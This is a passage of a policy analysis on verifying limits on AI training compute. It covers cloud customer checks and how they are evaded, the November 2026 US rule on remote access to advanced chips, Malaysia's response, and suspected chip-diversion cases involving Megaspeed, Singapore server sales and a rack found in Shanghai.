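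Large cloud providers are likely to be more careful than the firms in the experiment, which were numerous and often small and sold a cheap product by email. The five largest owners of AI compute hold most of the world's supply, and a customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract worth millions. A regulator could inspect every large provider each year, but could not do the same for several thousand incorporation firms. The 48% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often Amazon or Microsoft would fail to identify a large customer.

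The experiment's more worrying implication is that a front company applying to rent chips may have been set up by one of these firms. Its papers would be genuine, so a cloud provider could examine them carefully and still not learn who controlled the company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

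Banking history also suggests that the rules achieve little until somebody enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance is also expensive. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

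Customer checks under a treaty would also have less room for error than bank checks for money laundering. Bank checks can be worthwhile if they stop some criminals and hinder the rest, but one customer who secretly trained a forbidden model could defeat the purpose of a treaty.

### Ways around the checks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own, so they would largely be reporting on themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep the same records for their internal use. Heim and colleagues doubt that records alone would be enough, since provider and developer both gain from fast progress, and suggest that whistleblower schemes or even direct inspections may be needed. They have the same worry about developers with close financial ties to their providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon.

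Resellers, which rent chips in bulk and rent them out again, put another company between the provider and the user. The American customer rule treated domestic resellers as providers with the same duties. It also required providers to make foreign resellers check their own customers. If a foreign reseller failed to, the provider had 30 days to drop it. In most cases, the provider would still have had to trust what the reseller told it. BIS also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from its definition of a provider. Customers could have avoided the rule by renting from a subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

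The ownership test is also easy to avoid. Five people who each hold 20% of a company fall below the 25% threshold, so none would count as a beneficial owner unless the provider discovered that one had substantial control. For the few customers who want frontier-scale compute, Heim and colleagues suggest using the enhanced checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. That would be a sensible expense for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. But they warn that AI is making it easier to produce convincing fake documents.

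A customer could also use structuring with compute, splitting one training run between several providers to stay below the threshold at each. This would be harder than splitting cash. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if regulators set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. Few providers have enough capacity for a share that large, and connecting them over a network would slow the training.

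The argument is sound for a large breach of the limit but weaker for a small one. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP equally between two providers, and each would see only 75% of the limit. That would set off the 50% warning at both under Egan and Heim's scheme, but neither provider would know the other was involved unless they compared customers.

Egan and Heim propose making the comparison with private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists while keeping the other names secret. American competition law might restrict even this, although regulators have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats should not cause a problem. The technique would find a developer that used its own name with both companies, but not one that used two front companies with different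 names and nominal owners.

The strength of privacy objections depends heavily on what providers must disclose. Chip-hours and ownership records reveal little about how a model works, and providers already have most of them. Detailed measurements of traffic between chips are more sensitive because they might expose a developer's methods. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most of this information themselves and report only large runs or reasonable suspicions of a violation.

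Foreign customers also have reason to worry that their information could end up with another country's government. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services when directed, and that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to gain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information. This could work between allies, but it would be a poor check on a state that was itself behind the forbidden training run. Such a state could also order its own cloud companies to falsify their records.

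Strict rules in one country may send customers elsewhere. Banking partly addresses this problem through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets common standards and publicly lists countries with poor safeguards. Its members treat business from those countries with extra caution. Heim and colleagues suggest an equivalent for compute, in which countries could buy advanced chips only if they adopted the rules. The threat of losing access would work as long as the United States and its partners controlled the supply of those chips. It would do less about chips that countries already had, and it might encourage the excluded countries to build their own.

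### Could cloud records confirm Anthropic's delay?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so its providers should be well placed to check such a claim.

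Their billing records would do little to verify a delay. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, before it rented Colossus 1. Under the same assumptions as before, that much hardware could complete about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in six weeks. In that time, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 6% of the chips, and one as large as Grok 4's would take less than a third. Anthropic also needs its chips to serve customers and do research, so its bills might not fall during a genuine delay.

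Measurements from the clusters would be much better evidence. Providers could look for a large group of connected chips that stayed busy for weeks with little outside traffic, and check when that activity began against Anthropic's statement that the run will start in January. The statement would be quite credible if a large cluster changed abruptly in January from varied work to one steady job, and no similar pattern had appeared in the previous six weeks. A long, steady job in December would need an explanation.

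Amazon, Google and xAI would all have to check their records, since each can see only the chips it rents out. Amazon has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, the conflict of interest that worried Heim and colleagues. Google and xAI develop competing models and might be glad to expose a false statement by Anthropic, but Anthropic would have good reason not to want them studying its workloads. An independent auditor could examine all three companies' records and publish only the conclusion.

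The auditor would need a definition of the run that Anthropic had delayed. Developers experiment before a big run, and Egan and Heim note that a project's total compute can be two to four times what the final training run uses. Anthropic could do much of this preparation in December and truthfully call it smaller-scale research. Without an agreed limit in FLOP, the auditor could not tell where research ended and pretraining began.

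Even perfect records of chip use would show only that no large run took place, not that Anthropic had meant to start one in November or December. Contracts might help if the company had reserved a particular cluster from a particular date. The abandoned reporting rule would have helped more, because Anthropic would have had to tell BIS each quarter about any run above the threshold planned for the next six months. The original start date might then have been on file before anyone announced a delay.

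## The American remote-access rule of November 2026

Neither of the 2024 drafts took effect, but BIS has since made one kind of customer check compulsory. Since November 19, 2026, a company that sells advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States has had to find out whether the data centre rents computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an export control. Its purpose is to keep American computing power from rival states, and it sets no limit on what anyone else may train. Several of its methods would still be useful in a treaty. (BIS writes of "super intelligence" chips throughout, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". They are ordinary AI chips.)

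### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 BIS extended the restriction to chips shipped elsewhere "for an entity" based in China or Macau, so that a Chinese company could not buy them through a subsidiary abroad. But BIS did not expressly say in the 2023 rule whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it. Its earlier advice suggested that it was not. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

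A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but renting gave Chinese developers the same computing power with much less legal risk.

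### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides each application case by case.

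TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in American export rules. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The limit applies to the combined TPP of all the chips the companies have access to.

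By the National Law Review's conversion, exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Nvidia sells the B300 in a rack of 72, called the GB300 NVL72. Three of these racks stay just under the limit, and adding a fourth exceeds it.

Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would complete just under 10^25 FLOP in a year and cost about $13 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour. They would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than fifty for one as large as Grok 4's. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to compete at the frontier, but it is too high for the strictest treaty draft, MIRI's, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A customer just under the limit could cross that threshold in 39 days.

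The table converts this limit and four others into H100s, using the same assumptions.

| Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Time they would need for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: largest cluster outside monitoring | 16 | 500 years |
| BIS rule of 2026: access for covered companies | 758 | 10.6 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: chips per customer per year without a licence | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
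| *A Narrow Path*: limit on a cluster's speed | 10,000 | 290 days |
| Draft US reporting rule of 2024: cluster to be reported | 100,000 | 29 days |

BIS limits the capacity a customer can use at one time, while Egan and Heim would have added up its chip-hours. Capacity is easier to check because an inspector can count chips without knowing how long they ran. But a customer that stayed just under the limit could train for years without anyone needing a licence.

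A provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of its buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough. Sites that belong to unrelated companies would normally count separately. A Chinese developer that rented 757 H100s from each of 39 such companies would have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. The sites might become linked if the developer networked them for one training run, but each provider would see only its own share. This is the structuring problem again, though arranging 39 contracts and training across 39 sites would be slow and conspicuous.

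It is also unclear whose access BIS adds together. WilmerHale describes a total for all the covered companies at a site, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit for each company. On Katten's reading, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence.

### The seller has to know its customer's customers

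BIS starts with the company that sells the chips or servers, one step before the cloud provider, where Egan and Heim's scheme started. It expects the seller to get information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included ownership so that companies could not escape the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

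If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" in American export law already includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so not asking was always somewhat risky for a seller. The presumption goes further, because BIS no longer needs evidence about who is renting the chips.

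Inspectors would often face owners who cite commercial secrecy, so a treaty could usefully deny chip access to owners who stay silent. The MIRI draft's rule on switching off unexplained chips follows a similar principle.

The presumption gives a data centre a reason to answer, but no particular reason to answer truthfully. The data centre wants the chips and the seller wants the sale, so neither gains from investigating a doubtful customer closely. A front company with genuine papers, the kind Findley and colleagues found easy to set up, could pass both sets of checks.

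The seller must also consider who benefits indirectly from the computing power. BIS applies the limit when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier might therefore need a licence to sell chips to a data centre in Japan because one of the data centre's Japanese customers has a Chinese client. The data centre's operator may not know who its customers' clients are. This is probably the hardest part of the rule to comply with, and a treaty that forbade the training itself would not need such a provision.

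The duties continue after the sale. According to Jones Day, even if a sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one. If a data centre begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, its owner or operator needs its own licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule in this way.

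BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now maintains that a chip was always "for" a Chinese company if that company was the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the site's total compute. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer, the rental is below the new limit of 12 million TPP, but the older rule applies because the developer has 60% of the site's compute. If a site with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same developer, the rental is well below half of the site's compute but over the new limit. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

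### Five countries, the foundries and the exceptions

A second set of licence requirements depends on where the chips are going, whatever their use. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. According to Holland & Knight, a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

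Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report detailing the products. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same servers. The exemption does not cover remote access, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP in Johor to Chinese companies.

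The monthly reports are the part of the rule most like the chip registers in the treaty drafts. They will show BIS what American companies receive in five countries. But these are the companies BIS considers least risky, and it will learn about the others mainly from licence applications.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own chips made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer or that the designer meets the conditions for an authorised one. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption. According to Holland & Knight, only designers from Taiwan and certain groups of mostly allied countries can still qualify as authorised, which will immediately disrupt Israeli companies that do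 not already have approval. The foundry is a good place for a treaty to put such a check, because it must know whose design it is making.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. A data centre can provide a Chinese company with unlimited computing power for these systems without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The systems must do nothing other than make recommendations, and systems that generate new content do not qualify.

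This exception makes compliance depend on what the chips are used for, which customer checks cannot establish. A Chinese social media company could truthfully say it is renting 5,000 H100s for recommendations and later use them at night to train a language model, with no change in the ownership records.

Data centres that were providing such access before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also describe a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and could revise the rule afterwards.

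### The AI Diffusion Rule that it replaced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with easier terms for allied countries. An exception would have let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) each year without a licence. This is more than twice the new limit, but it applied to the new chips a customer obtained each year, regardless of who used them, while the new limit applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use, even on chips they don't own.

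The Diffusion Rule also limited where approved companies could place their chips. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an approved operator from one of the favoured countries could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries. The rule separately controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of some of the most advanced unreleased models.

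Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations, and for eighteen months companies had to guess which parts still reflected official policy. The November 2026 rule formally removed nearly all of the text, including the control on model weights.

The Diffusion Rule was closer to what a treaty would need, because its licences and yearly limits for most of the world would have given one government a fairly complete picture of where new chips were accumulating. The new rule is stricter towards Chinese customers and looser towards almost everyone else. A developer from India or Saudi Arabia could rent 100,000 H100s in a third country without exceeding the 12 million TPP limit, provided it did no work for a covered company.

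### Does BIS have the power to regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a company rents out computing power, the chips stay where they are. To cover such rentals, BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the same company keeps the chips in the same rack.

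WilmerHale doubts that the Act clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS seemed to think it needed more power, since it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

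The seller's duties seem the most likely to survive a court challenge, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. The duty on a foreign operator that already has its chips and the new reading of the 2023 rule are more doubtful. The new reading would make past rentals illegal, even though BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about those earlier arrangements contestable.

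BIS (2026) announced the rule in a statement that describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale take the phrase as a sign that departments were divided over whether to issue the rule. In Congress, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

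### Malaysia's first weeks under the rule

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. It had 55 data centres operating in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects in all, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The ministry planned to wait until Washington had officially explained the requirements before notifying all 117 projects, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported.

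A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised that Malaysia would comply. BIS had given Malaysia good reason to do so by warning in the rule that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026) reported an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's economic growth in 2027. This was CIMB's worst case, which assumed six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

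Malaysia's most definite instruction covered seven companies. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, and six related firms. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. A data centre can follow such an order fairly easily if the customer uses its own name, but finding every customer with a Chinese parent is much harder.

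Johari said that the Malaysian ministry had no details yet of operators' customers in China and was still collecting them, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, explained that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other people's servers, may not know who ultimately uses the computing power. Chip sellers now have to ask for these records, and many honest data centres may be unable to provide them at first.

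Malaysia plans to require data centres by law to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The disclosures will cover only chips under American export controls. This is enough to satisfy Washington, but a treaty's inspectors would also need to know about other AI chips, including any Huawei chips outside those controls.

The rule may already have stopped some deliveries. *No Permit, No Chips* (2026), an article on the Malaysian news site The Rakyat Post, reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to suspend shipments of AI servers to Malaysia. Regional cloud executives complained that BIS had set a deadline without explaining how to apply for a licence. BIS had, however, posted instructions for the reports that exempt American-owned data centres from the licence. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian utility with a data-centre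 business, fell 10.4%.

The 90-day deadline in BIS's text applies to data centres already providing significant computing power to covered companies, though The Rakyat Post describes it as if it applied to Malaysian operators in general. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers has no such deadline, but its suppliers need a licence for every new shipment. A pause in deliveries would therefore be evidence that the licence requirement for the five countries has had an effect, but it would not show that anyone had found a forbidden customer. Two weeks is too short to judge the customer checks.

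### How much of the rule could a treaty use?

The National Law Review article concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that needs special permission to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor could rent them in Virginia without breaking this rule, although other American laws might stop it. A treaty would almost certainly need to cover the United States, which has many of the world's largest data centres. China would want to know what OpenAI and Anthropic were training, but the rule does not give anyone that information.

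American policy towards China can also change quickly. In January 2026, ten months before restricting rentals, BIS opened the way for some direct sales by letting officials consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The United States can change its own controls as it likes, but parties to a treaty would need limits that stayed the same until they agreed to change them.

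BIS has power over foreign data centres mainly because their operators want American chips. That leverage is strong for now because Huawei produces far less than Nvidia. The threat of future export restrictions is much weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs, and it would have little effect on a data centre in China full of Huawei processors. Access to those sites under a treaty would have to come from the Chinese government, which could require its chipmakers to collect the same customer records from every buyer.

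## Suspected chip diversion through Singapore and Malaysia

Sellers were collecting paperwork on AI chips long before the November rule, and three investigations in Singapore and Malaysia are a good public test of how well it works. All three concern suspected diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user other than the one declared at sale. The evidence in each is at a very different stage, though the cases overlap in places and the press often treats them as one scandal.

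| Case | Established | Charged | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, a cloud company | It imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation | No charges announced | Whether chips went on to China, which the company denies |
| 917 servers sold in Singapore | Servers from American suppliers passed through Singapore to Malaysia | Five people and six companies | Where the servers went next, and how many held Nvidia chips |
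| A rack of 72 chips in Shanghai | Its maker had shipped it to a buyer in Malaysia | No charges announced | Who moved it to China, and how |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and is registered in Singapore. Nvidia made it an official partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. It placed chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres and rented computing power to customers such as Alibaba, which American rules then allowed. Thairath Online, citing customs data, puts Megaspeed's imports by November 2025 at about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. If the rest roughly matched an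 H100, Megaspeed had imported the equivalent of over 200,000 H100s, about seven times the number needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and one of its officials visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia that September. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that American officials found Nvidia products there still in their boxes. An Arabic account of the same article, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, adds that the officials worried someone would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no firm proof. Unopened boxes are ambiguous evidence, because honest companies often wait a quarter or two to install new chips.

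In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police checked the company in person and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. These dates come from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, summarised in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 more of Nvidia's newest processors, worth $787 million, in November 2025. Either the list did not bind the server makers that sell Nvidia's chips, or Nvidia had taken Megaspeed off it by then.

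Nvidia also visited 12 data centres in three countries and said in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, another Bloomberg article, found from trade records that Nvidia's tally for BIS was 50,000 chips too low, a shortfall of more than a third of everything Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's hardware.

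The discrepancy doesn't prove diversion, but 50,000 chips are more than enough for a forbidden training run. BIS could have found the discrepancy itself by comparing Nvidia's tally with the same trade records.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. But on November 13, 2026, the ministry said that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centres, CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reported. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication so far that Megaspeed's chips had left the country.

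Megaspeed also said that Singapore's investigation had ended without action against it. But the home ministry says police are still investigating the company and six people, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The police have finished investigating only Alice Huang. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over server declarations, but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company.

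The most serious allegation about the chips' destination comes from an unnamed Indonesian official. In The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), the official said that police had searched Megaspeed's Indonesian premises at the FBI's request and found unused racks with no chips. The official also said investigators believe much of the hardware went to China, but an anonymous account of a single search is weak evidence for such a large claim.

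Since the November blacklisting, suppliers sending goods covered by American export controls to Megaspeed have needed licences, and the Commerce Department normally refuses to grant them. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Interference may also have hindered the American investigation. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS about the case in 2025, and that BIS staff soon needed the head's approval to ask Nvidia for anything. BIS says it handles all enforcement "strictly by the book". A treaty's inspectors would need the right to demand sales records without permission from anyone close to the seller.

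### Why a count of chips goes out of date

An inspector who counts 10,000 chips in a building on March 1 knows only that they were there that day. If the owner moves them the next day and the inspector returns every three months, their absence could go unnoticed for nearly ninety days. In about fifty days, 29,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. The next visit might not reveal the absence if the owner had already brought the chips back.

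An inspector who visits 12 data centres over several weeks and records only the number of chips at each could count the same chips twice if they are moved between visits. Recording serial numbers or visiting every site on the same day would help prevent this. The inspector also needs an independent figure for how many chips there should be, and Nvidia's tally for Megaspeed was wrong. Electricity records can show whether a site is still drawing as much power as its declared chips need, but they can't account for chips that haven't been installed.

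On-site inspections are effective but too costly for routine use, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes reserving them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake. Remote location checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where Nvidia says it found Megaspeed's missing hardware.

### The 917 servers

The Singapore prosecutions concern different companies. After an anonymous tip, police raided 22 locations in February 2025, arrested nine people and charged three of them. Prosecutors allege that the three main defendants, from the Singapore technology business Aperia Group, falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*).

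In November 2026 prosecutors also charged two companies and an officer of both. The companies had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that the new charges are for money laundering, because prosecutors allege that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. The cases are still pending.

The suppliers had a statement naming the end user, and Singapore had customs declarations naming a final destination. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the declared destination may have been inaccurate (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Records showed that servers had gone to Malaysia, but Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help.

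The number of AI chips in the 917 servers is uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' total value at just over $100 million, or about $109,000 each. A server with eight H100s cost around $250,000 in 2025, so many of the 917 probably held fewer chips or weaker ones. The authorities don't claim that all of them held Nvidia chips. Even if every server had held eight H100s, the total would have been 7,336 chips, a quarter of the number needed for the hundred-day run.

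Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there wherever the servers end up, so the written declarations gave prosecutors grounds for charges. Such declarations can therefore help to punish diversion even when they fail to prevent it. A treaty would need faster enforcement, since the first alleged lie came fifteen months before the raids.

### The rack in Shanghai

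One of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks came to light because a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The loan documents listed the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. By BIS's measure of chip performance, the rack equals about 245 H100s, fifteen times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

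Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported that Gigabyte had the necessary export permits and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

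The permit covered the journey to Malaysia but could not control what happened afterwards. Gigabyte can cut off a customer that breaks its contract, but it first has to learn of the breach, and it believes it made further small deliveries to this customer in the meantime. Malaysia has required a permit to export such chips since July 2025 but requires none to import them, so the trade ministry had no import permits to compare with later exports.

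The serial number identified the first buyer and the final location, but nobody knows who had the rack in between. The filing included the number because a lender wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Another company at the same data centre disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so those servers are much harder to trace.

Customs records contained an earlier warning sign about the site. In May 2025 that second company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was far too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with advanced Nvidia chips. Customs software could flag such a mismatch on the day of the declaration, but someone would still have to open the boxes to confirm the contents.

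Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. Gigabyte's customer is not among the seven blacklisted companies, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

### How many chips reach China?

Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to members of Congress that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

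Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That is 1.5% to 8% of all the AI compute sold by then, and enough for 10 to 55 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. This estimate remains the most useful because it comes with a range.

Other figures are narrower and work better as minimums. According to a Bengali summary, বং-সময় সংবাদ's *মার্কিন নিষেধাজ্ঞা সত্ত্বেও চীনে এনভিডিয়া এআই চিপস $ 1 বিলিয়ন বিক্রি হয়েছিল*, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to estimate that smugglers had sold about $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in three months. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 32,000 chips a quarter, roughly enough for one 10^26 run. Black-market prices are probably higher, so the true number may be lower. Reuters searched Chinese central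 bank records of loan collateral and found up to $270 million in AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money, though not all of it was necessarily smuggled.

American criminal cases cover only part of the trade. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida, alleging that they sent 400 older A100 chips to China. The next month it announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro over servers worth about $2.5 billion, sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, even a careful count of the machines in a building can be wrong unless inspectors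 also check that the machines work.

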